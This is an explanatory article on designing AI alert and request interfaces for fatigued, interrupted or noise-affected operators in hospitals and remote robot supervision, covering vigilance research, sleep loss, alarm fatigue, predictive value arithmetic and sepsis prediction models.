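# Designing AI interfaces for tired, distracted and busy operators in hospitals and field robotics

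## What does it mean to design for the operator's state?

Designing for the operator's state means designing an AI system to suit how tired its operator is, how noisy the room is and what else the operator has to do. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and has a long history in cockpits and control rooms. Hospitals and robot fleets now face the same problem because they use AI systems that do part of a job alone and leave the rest to a person, often at an hour or in a place where it is hard to think.

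At 3:40 in the morning, a nurse on a general ward is nearly eight hours into a night shift and is drawing up an antibiotic for one of six patients. An AI system uses the ward's electronic records to estimate how likely each patient is to become suddenly and dangerously ill. Its estimate for the patient in bed 4 has just crossed a threshold, and a message appears on the medication trolley's screen while a pump beeps in the next bay. The nurse cannot find out whether the message is right or another false alarm without putting down the syringe.

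A supervisor at a desk might be six hours into a shift, looking after twenty delivery robots in another city. The robots drive themselves, but when one meets something its software can't resolve, such as a fallen tree across the pavement, it stops and sends a video clip with a question. After forty minutes without a question, three arrive within a minute, while the supervisor is on the phone to a customer about a late parcel.

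Both scenes are invented, but they are close to existing work. Sumner, Chew and colleagues (2026), in *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care*, followed nurses on three general wards in Singapore through whole shifts. On an average night, a registered nurse spent 96 minutes handling medication and 92 minutes each on typing into records and reading them, and did two or more things at once for 117 minutes. The load was lightest between 4 and 5 a.m. and heaviest between 6 and 7. Those nurses had four or five patients each, so a night with six patients is heavier than theirs.

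The nurse's AI system also has real counterparts. One is CONCERN, which turns the pattern of nurses' checks on a patient into an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The supervisor has counterparts at the robotaxi company Waymo, which reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo said the agents give advice and do not directly control the cars, in answers covered by Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

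### The terms

The nurse and the supervisor are both operators, meaning people who use, supervise or answer an AI system during work. Operator state is how able the operator is to take in information and act at a given moment. *WAUC*, a paper on a database of workload measurements, quotes the psychologist Robert Hockey, who called it "the variable capacity of the operator for effective task performance". In Hockey's definition, that capacity depends on the task and the surroundings as well as the body, so the nurse's state at 3:40 depends on both last night's sleep and the pump.

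Fatigue is a reduced ability to perform because of sleep loss, time of day or long periods of work. This is close to the definition used by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. *The impact of staff fatigue on patient safety*, an inquiry by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), adopted the aviation wording because healthcare had no definition of its own. In its reply to HSSIB, a group within the NHS Staff Council said it planned to publish a consensus definition by the end of September 2026.

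Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity the current tasks demand. It can be too low as well as too high. *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data*, a study set in drone swarm piloting, counts an operator as non-functional when either underloaded or overloaded. The robot supervisor goes from one to the other in about a minute. The same study describes a state in between, where someone keeps up performance with very high mental effort, so good results are weak evidence that an operator has mental capacity to spare.

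A distraction draws attention away from a task, while an interruption stops the task. Not all researchers separate the two. *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* treats an interruption as a temporary break in activity, while *Development and Evaluation of Psychometric Properties of a Chinese Version Questionnaire*, on emergency nursing, also counts distractions that pull attention from the patient as interruptions. The distinction matters for design because the remedies differ. Someone can silence a beeping pump, but a message appears on the trolley because a designer chose to put it there.

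*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) defines an alert as a software-generated message arising from a rule, an order, an entry in the record or a predictive model, and distinguishes it from a monitor alarm, which comes from a device measuring the patient. An interruptive alert stops the user's work until the user answers or dismisses it, while a passive alert appears as an icon or a coloured flag and lets work continue. Overriding an alert means dismissing it or declining its advice. Xie and colleagues warn against reading overrides as a sign of fatigue or carelessness, since the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may have a good reason.

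### Fatigue and alert fatigue

The word "fatigue" can mislead here, because people can have alert fatigue without being tired. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving many of them, especially false or irrelevant ones. A well-rested doctor can have it by mid-morning. If an exhausted nurse misses an accurate alert, the only one that week, the cause may be tiredness instead. Staff told HSSIB that hospitals use "fatigue" for alarm fatigue and compassion fatigue as well as for tiredness, and the investigators found that the lack of a consistent definition was a key barrier to reporting tiredness as a risk. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of the literature on device alarms, set out to harmonise definitions of alarm fatigue and found that many publications gave only a loose description or none.

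The remedies for fatigue and alert fatigue have little in common. Fatigue calls for sleep, breaks, shorter shifts and enough staff, while alert fatigue calls for fewer and more relevant alerts.

The two interact, which is probably why people confuse them. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors described alert fatigue as worse late at night, on after-hours shifts and at the end of a shift. It was also worse at the very start of a shift, when they knew too little about the patients to respond properly. Tiredness is unlikely to explain that. Some doctors dismissed alerts by habit without feeling fatigued by them. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, but they show that a hospital cannot tell which of the two problems it has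 by counting dismissed alerts.

### Two decisions

Designing for the operator's state means deciding how the system presents information and when it requests human attention. The designer chooses how long a message is, what comes first, whether it arrives as text, colour or sound, and how much of the reasoning to include. The designer also decides whether the system should request attention at all, from whom and when, and whether other work must stop until someone answers.

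Designers decide whether the software shows the nurse a line such as "Bed 4: risk rising, check breathing" or a panel with a graph and a list of contributing factors. They also decide whether it sends a message at 3:40, waits two minutes until the antibiotic is ready, or marks the patient list for the nurse to see at the next look. For the supervisor, the software can show a clip with two routes to choose from, or a live picture and an empty text box. It can show three requests at once or hold two of them back.

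An alert needs both the right length and the right timing. One of the doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed paid most attention to alerts of about ten words. Another routinely dismissed prompts to update a resuscitation plan because they appeared when the doctor had opened a patient's chart for something else. Shortening those prompts to ten words would not have helped. Passive alerts don't interrupt, but the doctors often failed to notice them. It also matters who receives an alert. One doctor said that teams put off alerts sent to all their members because "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job".

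A request for attention can also put someone other than the patient it concerns at risk. For example, a message about bed 4 might interrupt a nurse who is preparing another patient's antibiotic. *Identifying Nurses at Risk of Nursing Interruptions During Medication Administration* cites a cohort of 257 nurses and 3,308 patients in a children's intensive care unit, where phone calls that interrupted night-shift nurses were associated with 35% higher odds of a medication error.

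### Fixed, scheduled and adaptive designs

A fixed design is built for a tired, busy user and stays the same for everyone. Messages are short, the most urgent item comes first, and a late answer causes no danger. The robot at the fallen tree, for example, stays where it is. The argument for a fixed design is that tiredness is ordinary. Clinical Human Factors Group's *Fatigue risk management in healthcare* (2026) describes fatigue as a widely accepted feature of working life in the sector, and in the 2024 NHS staff survey, which HSSIB cites, about two in five staff in acute hospitals were always or often worn out by the end of a shift. HSSIB also learned that staff are poor judges of how fatigued they are, which counts against a simplified mode that users switch on when they feel they need it. The drawback of a fixed design is that a fresh nurse at nine in the evening gets the same short message,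 when the graph might have been useful.

A scheduled design changes according to facts the organisation already has, such as the time, the roster and the number of patients per nurse. The ward's system could hold back routine prompts between 6 and 7 a.m., when the Singapore nurses were busiest. The robot company could move some of the supervisor's robots to a colleague after the eighth hour. Aviation has long managed crews using the same kind of information. ICAO supports two methods, one of which is prescriptive and requires companies to keep to duty time limits that the state sets.

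A roster seems to give some indication of how tired staff are, but it doesn't show how long they slept or whether they got their breaks. In one English hospital trust, 58% of the night staff who answered a survey reported microsleeps on shift, which are lapses into sleep of 3 to 15 seconds. In another trust, which asked its staff more generally about the previous three months, the figure was 23%. The questions and the respondents differed, so the gap is only a rough guide. HSSIB also describes a case in which two members of staff checked a chemotherapy infusion and a young person still received the wrong one. The staff were 8 hours and 40 minutes into a 12.5-hour day shift, in the mid-afternoon dip of the body clock. A design based on the roster could have allowed for that, but not for the fact that they had slept five or six hours and had had few breaks.

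An adaptive design tries to fill that gap by sensing the operator's state and responding to it. *One size does not fit all*, a study with an aviation-like simulator, describes the usual approach, in which a machine-learning model uses data from wearable sensors to classify the operator's mental state, and the system then triggers a countermeasure. For the robot supervisor, the system might delay less urgent requests while signs of overload last. Whether sensors can recognise such states reliably outside a laboratory is a separate and difficult question.

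Adaptive designs can introduce an error that the simpler ones avoid. If the model wrongly classifies the nurse as overloaded, the system may hold back a message that the nurse could have handled. A fixed design cannot make this mistake because it doesn't estimate the person's state. A fair test therefore compares an adaptive system with a good fixed design, because outperforming a cluttered interface that wasn't designed for tired people proves little. Designers can also mix the approaches, for instance by keeping messages short for everyone and using the roster to decide who receives them.

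### When the safeguard is a person

Many AI systems are deployed on the assumption that a person will catch their mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the deterioration system gets 2% of its assessments wrong and a rested nurse catches 90% of those errors. Then 0.2% of all assessments are wrong and get through. If the same nurse catches only 60% at 5 a.m., 0.8% get through, four times as many, with no change to the software. In general, if a person catches a share *c* of errors in good conditions and a smaller share *c′* in bad ones, the number that get through grows by a factor of (1 − *c′*)/(1 − *c*). For a given drop in the catch rate, this factor is larger for checks that did better in testing, so a fall from 99% to 90% lets through ten times as many errors.

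Adding a second person helps less than one would hope, because people on the same shift tire together. If two rested checkers each independently miss one error in ten, both will miss the same error one time in a hundred. If each misses three in ten when tired, that rises to nine times in a hundred. Two people did the chemotherapy check, and the trust concluded that fatigue was "likely to have been a factor".

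Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only with the power to change what happens (causal power), enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), the ability to choose an action and carry it through (self-control) and the intention to do the job properly. Training and a stop button can provide knowledge and power in advance, but the operator needs self-control at the moment of the check. Severe sleep loss can remove it. So can boredom, as when someone oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, an example from the paper. Time pressure can weaken the other conditions, since a nurse with three seconds to read a warning may not learn enough from it, whatever the screen contains.

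A system can itself put operators in a state where they no longer check its work properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that people who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping once there are enough decisions, and that stepping in only for exceptions depends on vigilance, which declines over time. Delegating more of the work can also slow operators down when the automation fails. In the experiment in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts it had missed than people with less, and their workload was not significantly lower. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) considers slowing an AI system, or limiting what it decides, until human supervisors can keep pace, but acknowledges that this gives up some of the reason for having the system.

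How much the operator's state affects safety depends on whether the system catches the operator's mistakes. Requests can pile up faster than people can answer them, as they did for Waymo's robotaxis in December 2025, and a tired remote assistant in a hurry may give bad advice. The companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned in 2026 all said their driving software would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. If so, an assistant's mistake causes little more than a delay. But Markey's office points to a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this claim. If a car will act on bad advice, a tired or rushed assistant can endanger the people in and around it.

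## What do tiredness, noise and competing tasks do to an operator?

A nurse who catches fewer of an AI system's errors at 5 a.m. than at noon may be short of sleep, worn down by hours of watching, unable to pick out one alarm among several, or halfway through another job. These conditions often occur together on a ward, but they have different effects. For example, sleep loss makes reactions unreliable, while interruptions make people lose their place in a task. Experimenters have mostly studied the conditions one at a time, with healthy volunteers doing simple tasks, so it is important to check whether each effect also occurs at work.

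### Long watching

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers looking for German submarines missed more and more of them as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In the clock test he designed, observers watched a clock hand move in regular jumps against a plain white background for two hours and had to report its rare double jumps (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. This decline in detecting rare signals over a period of watching is called the vigilance decrement. Later experiments suggest that at least half of the loss comes in the first 15 minutes, so a break every two hours would come too late to prevent most of it.

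Mackworth also tested remedies, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a reason to doubt that a banner telling reviewers to stay alert would help much.

A fall in detections can have two quite different causes. The observer may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or merely more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates them by counting false alarms as well as hits. If *H* is the share of signals that the observer reports and *F* is the share of non-signals that the observer wrongly reports, then

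sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *c* means a more reluctant observer. Suppose someone starts with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, so that *d′* is about 2 and *c* is 0, and an hour later the hits have dropped to 69%. If false alarms have dropped too, to 7%, *d′* is still 2 and the person has only become more cautious. If they have risen to 31%, *d′* has halved and caution hasn't changed.

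Researchers have argued since 1963 about which of these happens. In a 1995 meta-analysis that the review describes, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority, with an average effect size of 0.73. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of the tasks are so easy that observers make almost no false alarms even at the start. False alarms then can't fall much further, so growing caution looks like lost sensitivity. According to the review, this can happen, but it doesn't justify rejecting sensitivity loss altogether. A third possibility is that people stop paying attention for short periods. When one group reanalysed a large experiment with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity.

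The argument matters to designers because the remedy depends on the cause. If sensitivity is the problem, stronger and longer-lasting signals help because they are easier to detect. Caution may have more to do with expectation. On one account, observers start by overestimating how common signals are, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Someone checking an AI system that is nearly always right would similarly learn to expect few errors. People who train with frequent signals go on to detect more of them, even when signals later become rare. Airports already add simulated threats to real baggage images, and a designer could similarly mix cases with known errors into a reviewer's queue, though this would add some work.

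Psychologists also disagree about why people get worse at watching over time. Overload theorists hold that watching is hard work that drains a limited mental capacity faster than the watcher can restore it. In support of this view, *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which performance fell further when the task also required spatial memory. Underload theorists hold that watching is so monotonous that the mind wanders. Early versions of their theory attributed the decline to falling arousal, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that this couldn't explain why people find watching effortful and stressful. Later versions, which emphasise mind-wandering, avoid this problem.

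The first theory suggests giving someone who supervises twenty robots less work, and the second suggests giving them more. Experiments with several displays don't settle which is right. In one that the National Academies describe, the performance of people monitoring three displays declined from the first signal. In others, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours showed little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. Both theories are probably right some of the time.

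### Watching at work

Regulators have used the laboratory findings to set rules, such as a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening. But Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database and only four that had tested it in real work. They then tested it in real work themselves, using the decisions of 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England.

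The specialists read as many as 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break and did not get worse at finding cancer. Their recall rate, the share of women they wanted to call back for more tests, fell from 4.66% to 3.24% because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average reading time also fell, from 74 seconds per woman to 55. In one arm of the trial, the two specialists who read each batch of mammograms went through it in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so easier cases coming later can't explain the changes.

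Norwegian data are less reassuring. In *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance whether they read short or long batches*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. They estimated that sensitivity, here the share of cancers a radiologist flagged, fell from 88.6% at the tenth case in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. They counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist caught it, so their estimates leave out cancers that both overlooked. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers in both countries became more cautious about flagging cases as a batch went on, and that this increased missed cancers more in Norway because readers there started from a different balance between misses and false alarms.

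Mammograms also differ from radar in ways that a designer can copy. The image stays on the screen until the reader finishes, and readers largely set their own pace and breaks. In a study of airport baggage screeners who controlled the timing, a decline appeared only when the load was high. An AI system that queues its doubtful cases for review can work like mammography. A live feed from a moving robot is closer to radar, so the English result is little reassurance about the person supervising it.

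### Sleep loss

Sleep loss is easier to study, because experimenters can control how long people sleep. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania reported an experiment on 48 volunteers aged 21 to 38. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to sleep 8, 6 or 4 hours a night for two weeks, or not at all for three days, according to Science News' *Sleep debt exacts deceptive cost*. One test measured how fast volunteers responded to a signal and counted any response slower than half a second as a lapse. Those who slept eight hours had at most one lapse in ten minutes, while those who slept less had up to 16, Van Dongen told HealthDay's *When You Don't Snooze, You Lose*.

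By the end of the two weeks, people on six hours or less performed as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without any sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness suggest they were largely unaware of how impaired they were. Lapses increased with the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18, which adds up to about 30 excess hours over two weeks. Few people would consider six hours a night an emergency, and a nurse could easily get less between shifts.

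The time of day adds to the effect. Pressure to sleep builds the longer a person is awake, while the body clock pushes towards sleep at night whether or not the person is tired. *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, published in February 2026, shows the two acting together. Well-rested volunteers performed about equally well across a 16-hour day. Those who had been awake for 21 hours by early morning were sleepier, less vigilant and slower at processing information. A night nurse who was up all day before the shift is in a similar position.

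People also differ in how badly the same loss of sleep affects them, and a roster doesn't show these differences. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that a person's vulnerability to sleep loss behaves like a stable trait.

Lapses are a particular problem for interface design because they are intermittent. A tired person may answer nine messages at normal speed and then take several seconds to react to the tenth, a delay that an average response time would hide. A message that stays on the screen, and goes to a colleague if nobody answers, does not rely on the operator being alert when it appears, as a message that quickly disappears does.

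### Time of day in medicine

Researchers who build AI systems sometimes cite a study of mammogram reading as evidence that doctors tire. Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, analysed test readings by 197 radiologists at workshops. Specificity changed with the hour:

| Time of reading | Specificity |
|---|---|
| 8–10 a.m. | 82.74% |
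| 10 a.m.–12 noon | 71.7% |
| 2–4 p.m. | 81.39% |
| 4–6 p.m. | 73.95% |

For every 100 women without cancer, radiologists would have wrongly flagged about 17 in the early morning and 28 in the late morning. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite this increase in false alarms to show that experts' reliability changes over time, but they leave out the afternoon figures.

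Specificity recovered to 81% after lunch, which is hard to explain if tiredness built up steadily through the day. A break might explain the recovery, but so might the workshop timetable. The conference version of the study, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, reports 197 reading assessments, which suggests one per radiologist. If so, the table compares different people at different hours rather than following the same people through the day. Alshabibi and colleagues adjusted for experience and specialist training, but the groups may have differed in other ways. A third of the test cases were malignant, compared with fewer than 1% in the English screening programme, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. Lesion sensitivity, the ability to find the cancers, did not change significantly with the time of day. The study is evidence that false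 alarms varied with the time of day in this setting, but it can't show that fatigue was the cause.

Data from ordinary practice are mixed. American researchers found that the odds of recall rose with every hour of the day in about 97,000 mammography examinations, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*. An outside radiologist told The Hospitalist that differences in volumes or ages could also explain the rise. In England, recall was highest in the first session of the working day. Both patterns could be real, because the American study measured the hour of the day and the English study measured cases since the last break.

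The evidence on night work is more consistent. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* describes a study in which 32 radiologists in advanced training read 10,090 body scans at a single hospital. They made clinically important errors in 2% of daytime readings and 3% of night readings, and erred more in the second half of a night shift than in the first. The night rate was higher for 69% of the readers, so a few weak readers on nights don't account for the whole difference. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a similar result for trainees on long shifts, whose rate of major discrepancies rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. Night patients may be sicker and their scans harder to read, and none of these studies assigned people to shifts at random. Still, the rate rose within shifts, as one would expect if fatigue contributed to errors.

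### Noise and missed alarms

One sound can make another inaudible, an effect called masking. The inner ear sorts sound by frequency, and a loud sound raises the level at which other sounds near its frequency become audible. A pump or another bed's alarm can therefore mask a new alarm that would be obvious in a quiet room. In his 1982 guidelines for aircraft warnings, the hearing researcher Roy Patterson advised making a warning at least 15 decibels louder than the level at which it first becomes audible over the cockpit noise. An alarm with several widely spaced frequencies is also harder to mask than a single tone. Designers can only find out whether their alarm can be heard on a ward by testing it with the other equipment running.

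People can also miss an audible sound because a visual task has taken up their attention. In a 2011 experiment by Macdonald and Lavie, volunteers looked at a cross on a screen and judged either the colour of its lines, which was easy, or their lengths, which was hard. On the final trial, a tone sounded as the cross appeared. Of the people doing the hard task, 79% failed to notice it, significantly more than with the easy task. Nobody had told them to expect a tone, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a nurse would miss an alarm. But pilots do expect alarms, and some missed a landing-gear alarm while coping with dangerous winds in a flight simulator experiment that Dehais and colleagues published in 2014.

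Turning up the volume helps when noise masks a signal, but it may not help someone whose attention is elsewhere, and it adds to the noise for everyone else. In experiments that the National Academies reviewed, signals that people could both see and hear worked better than signals they could only see or only hear. The nurse with the syringe would need the visual signal to appear near the syringe.

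Hospital staff often work in conditions that can cause both problems. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), a researcher spent 53 hours watching nursing staff in an American hospital. A nurse typing at a computer might be surrounded by a bed alarm, a blinking call light, rapid beeps from the central monitor and several conversations. Staff struggled to tell competing alarms apart, and an alarm's loudness and pitch did not always match its urgency. The researcher was looking for obstacles to using robots and did not count missed alarms, so the study does not measure the harm these conditions cause.

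### Interruptions and competing tasks

When someone switches to another task, the intention to finish the first one starts to fade from memory. The psychologists Altmann and Trafton proposed that people recover it by rehearsing, before they switch, what they were about to do, or by finding a reminder in their surroundings when they return. An operator who must respond to an alarm instantly has no time to rehearse, and a screen that has moved on to another page no longer shows the reminder.

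Interruptions of a few seconds can make people lose their place in a task. In 2014 Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick interrupted people who were working through a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error did not increase, so people could still do each step properly. This result is worrying for designers of pop-up messages, because few people can read and dismiss one in much less than three seconds.

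The best-known evidence from hospitals is a 2010 study by Westbrook and colleagues, in which observers followed 98 nurses at two Sydney hospitals as they prepared and gave 4,271 doses of medication. Each interruption was associated with 12.7% more clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, and 12.1% more procedural failures, such as not checking the patient's identity. Nurses made a clinical error in 25.3% of uninterrupted doses and 38.9% of doses with three interruptions.

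Overall, the interrupted doses had a clinical error rate of about 25%, no higher than the uninterrupted ones. The increase those percentages describe appears in the statistical model and in the doses with several interruptions, and only about 175 doses had three. Complicated patients may also have both more interruptions and more errors. The study supports a link between repeated interruptions and mistakes, but it is weak evidence that any single interruption does harm. Some interruptions also prevent harm, such as a colleague's warning that a patient is getting worse.

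Nurses already make their own reminders. In the American hospital, one nurse folded a sheet of printer paper into six sections and wrote a word or two for each task, with a box to tick. Staff in every unit relied on paper notes even though they had electronic records. An AI system could help in the same way by keeping the interrupted page open and marking the last completed step. It could also leave its message on a list so the nurse doesn't have to remember it.

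### Which effects can designers rely on?

The evidence is strongest for sleep loss. Experimenters have randomly assigned people to lose sleep, and *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* notes that the effects on performance have been replicated many times. Effects on reaction-time tests are moderate to large, even when the test lasts only three minutes. Laboratory studies also provide good evidence that people lose their place after an interruption, but how much this harms patients is uncertain.

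The vigilance decrement is easy to produce in a laboratory, and researchers have also found it in jumping spiders. Whether it affects a particular job seems to depend on who sets the pace and whether the signal stays until someone responds. Masking follows from how hearing works. The missed-alarm experiments show that attention can fail, but they don't measure how often it does on a ward. The most doubtful claim is that doctors' accuracy follows a predictable curve through the working day. A hospital that wanted to schedule an AI system's requests around such a curve would need to measure its own staff first.

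## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

Even rested people in quiet rooms ignore alerts, often because they have learned from experience that most are wrong. When an event is rare, most alerts about it will be false even if the system is fairly accurate.

### Why most alerts are wrong

The share of alerts that are correct is the system's positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on three quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of patients who will deteriorate. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of those patients whom the system flags, and specificity, *Sp*, is the share of all other patients whom it correctly leaves alone. Among *N* patients, the system produces *N* × *p* × *Se* true alerts and *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts cancels *N*:

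PPV = *p* × *Se* / [*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)]

Suppose a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. It flags 16 of the 20, along with 10% of the other 980, which is 98 people. Only 16 of its 114 alerts, or 14%, are correct, because there are 49 stable patients for every one who deteriorates.

Raising the system's sensitivity to 100%, so that it caught all 20 patients, would increase its PPV only to 17%. Keeping sensitivity at 80% and raising specificity to 98% would increase the PPV to 45%. But designers usually have to trade sensitivity against specificity, because most systems calculate a risk score and issue an alert when it passes a threshold. A higher threshold prevents false alerts but also misses more patients.

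Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how staff respond. The response rates in this table are invented to show how:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| True alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 20 |
| PPV | 14% | 38% |
| Alerts that staff act on (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Patients helped | 8 | about 11 |

The strict setting finds four fewer patients but helps about three more, because an alert protects a patient only if someone acts on it. Staff also spend less time on false alarms, following up about 18 instead of 49. The number of patients helped is *N* × *p* × *Se* × *r*, where *r* is the share of alerts that staff act on. The strict setting does better here only if *r* rises from 50% to more than 67%. At 60%, it would help about seven patients, fewer than the sensitive setting. To choose a threshold,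 a hospital therefore needs to know the model's accuracy and also how its staff respond at each setting, which few hospitals measure.

### Alarms and alerts in hospitals

Intensive care units had this problem long before they had AI. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm recorded for 461 patients in five units of a San Francisco medical center over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent text messages. About 382,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

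Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. The share was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest, and 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an unusually slow rhythm. Many of the true alarms did not require treatment. Ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, set off 168 true alarms, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm each time. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines advise drug treatment. PPV therefore overstates how useful an alarm is if it counts every accurate alarm as a success.

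A few patients accounted for much of the total. One, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, set off 45% of the alarms that the nurses checked, so the 88.8% figure may not be typical of other units. Another set off 211 alarms an hour for six days. That patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, and nobody had raised the alarm limit from the standard 130.

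Wearable monitors now bring continuous measurement and its alarms to general wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies, 48 of which examined alerting. Of those 48, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some wards switched the alarms off. The review did not grade the studies' quality, so these counts show how often researchers report the problem but not how serious it is.

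Software alerts are also numerous. The records system at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, produced 3.7 million interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025). *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites another health system with 53,106 a month on its inpatient wards, which took up about 71 hours of staff time. That averages about five seconds per alert, but even an interruption that short can make people lose their place in a task.

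### Sepsis prediction

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have been keen to predict sepsis with AI. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a prediction model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021 on 38,455 hospitalisations. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that in this test the model caught 33% of sepsis cases with 83% specificity, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

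Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still had the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For each system, they used the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

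| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

The formula gives nearly the same values. For Michigan, it gives (0.041 × 0.60) / (0.041 × 0.60 + 0.959 × 0.17), or 13%. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct because the model had higher specificity there. The first version's PPV at the same sensitivity was between 7% and 14%, so the new model is an improvement. But its threshold for catching 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 between hospitals, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

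These percentages count each visit once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can cross the threshold repeatedly. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 31,951 hospitalisations around Boston. When counted by hospitalisation, 14.5% of alerts were correct, or about six false alerts for each true one, but this fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, when counted by prediction, which is closer to what a nurse would experience.

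Their results also show that a higher base rate doesn't guarantee more accurate alerts. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, but only 14% of the older group's alerts were correct, compared with 23% of the younger group's. Among patients without sepsis, the model flagged about a third of the older group and fewer than 1% of the younger group. A ward for elderly patients could therefore get many more false alerts than the hospital's average suggests.

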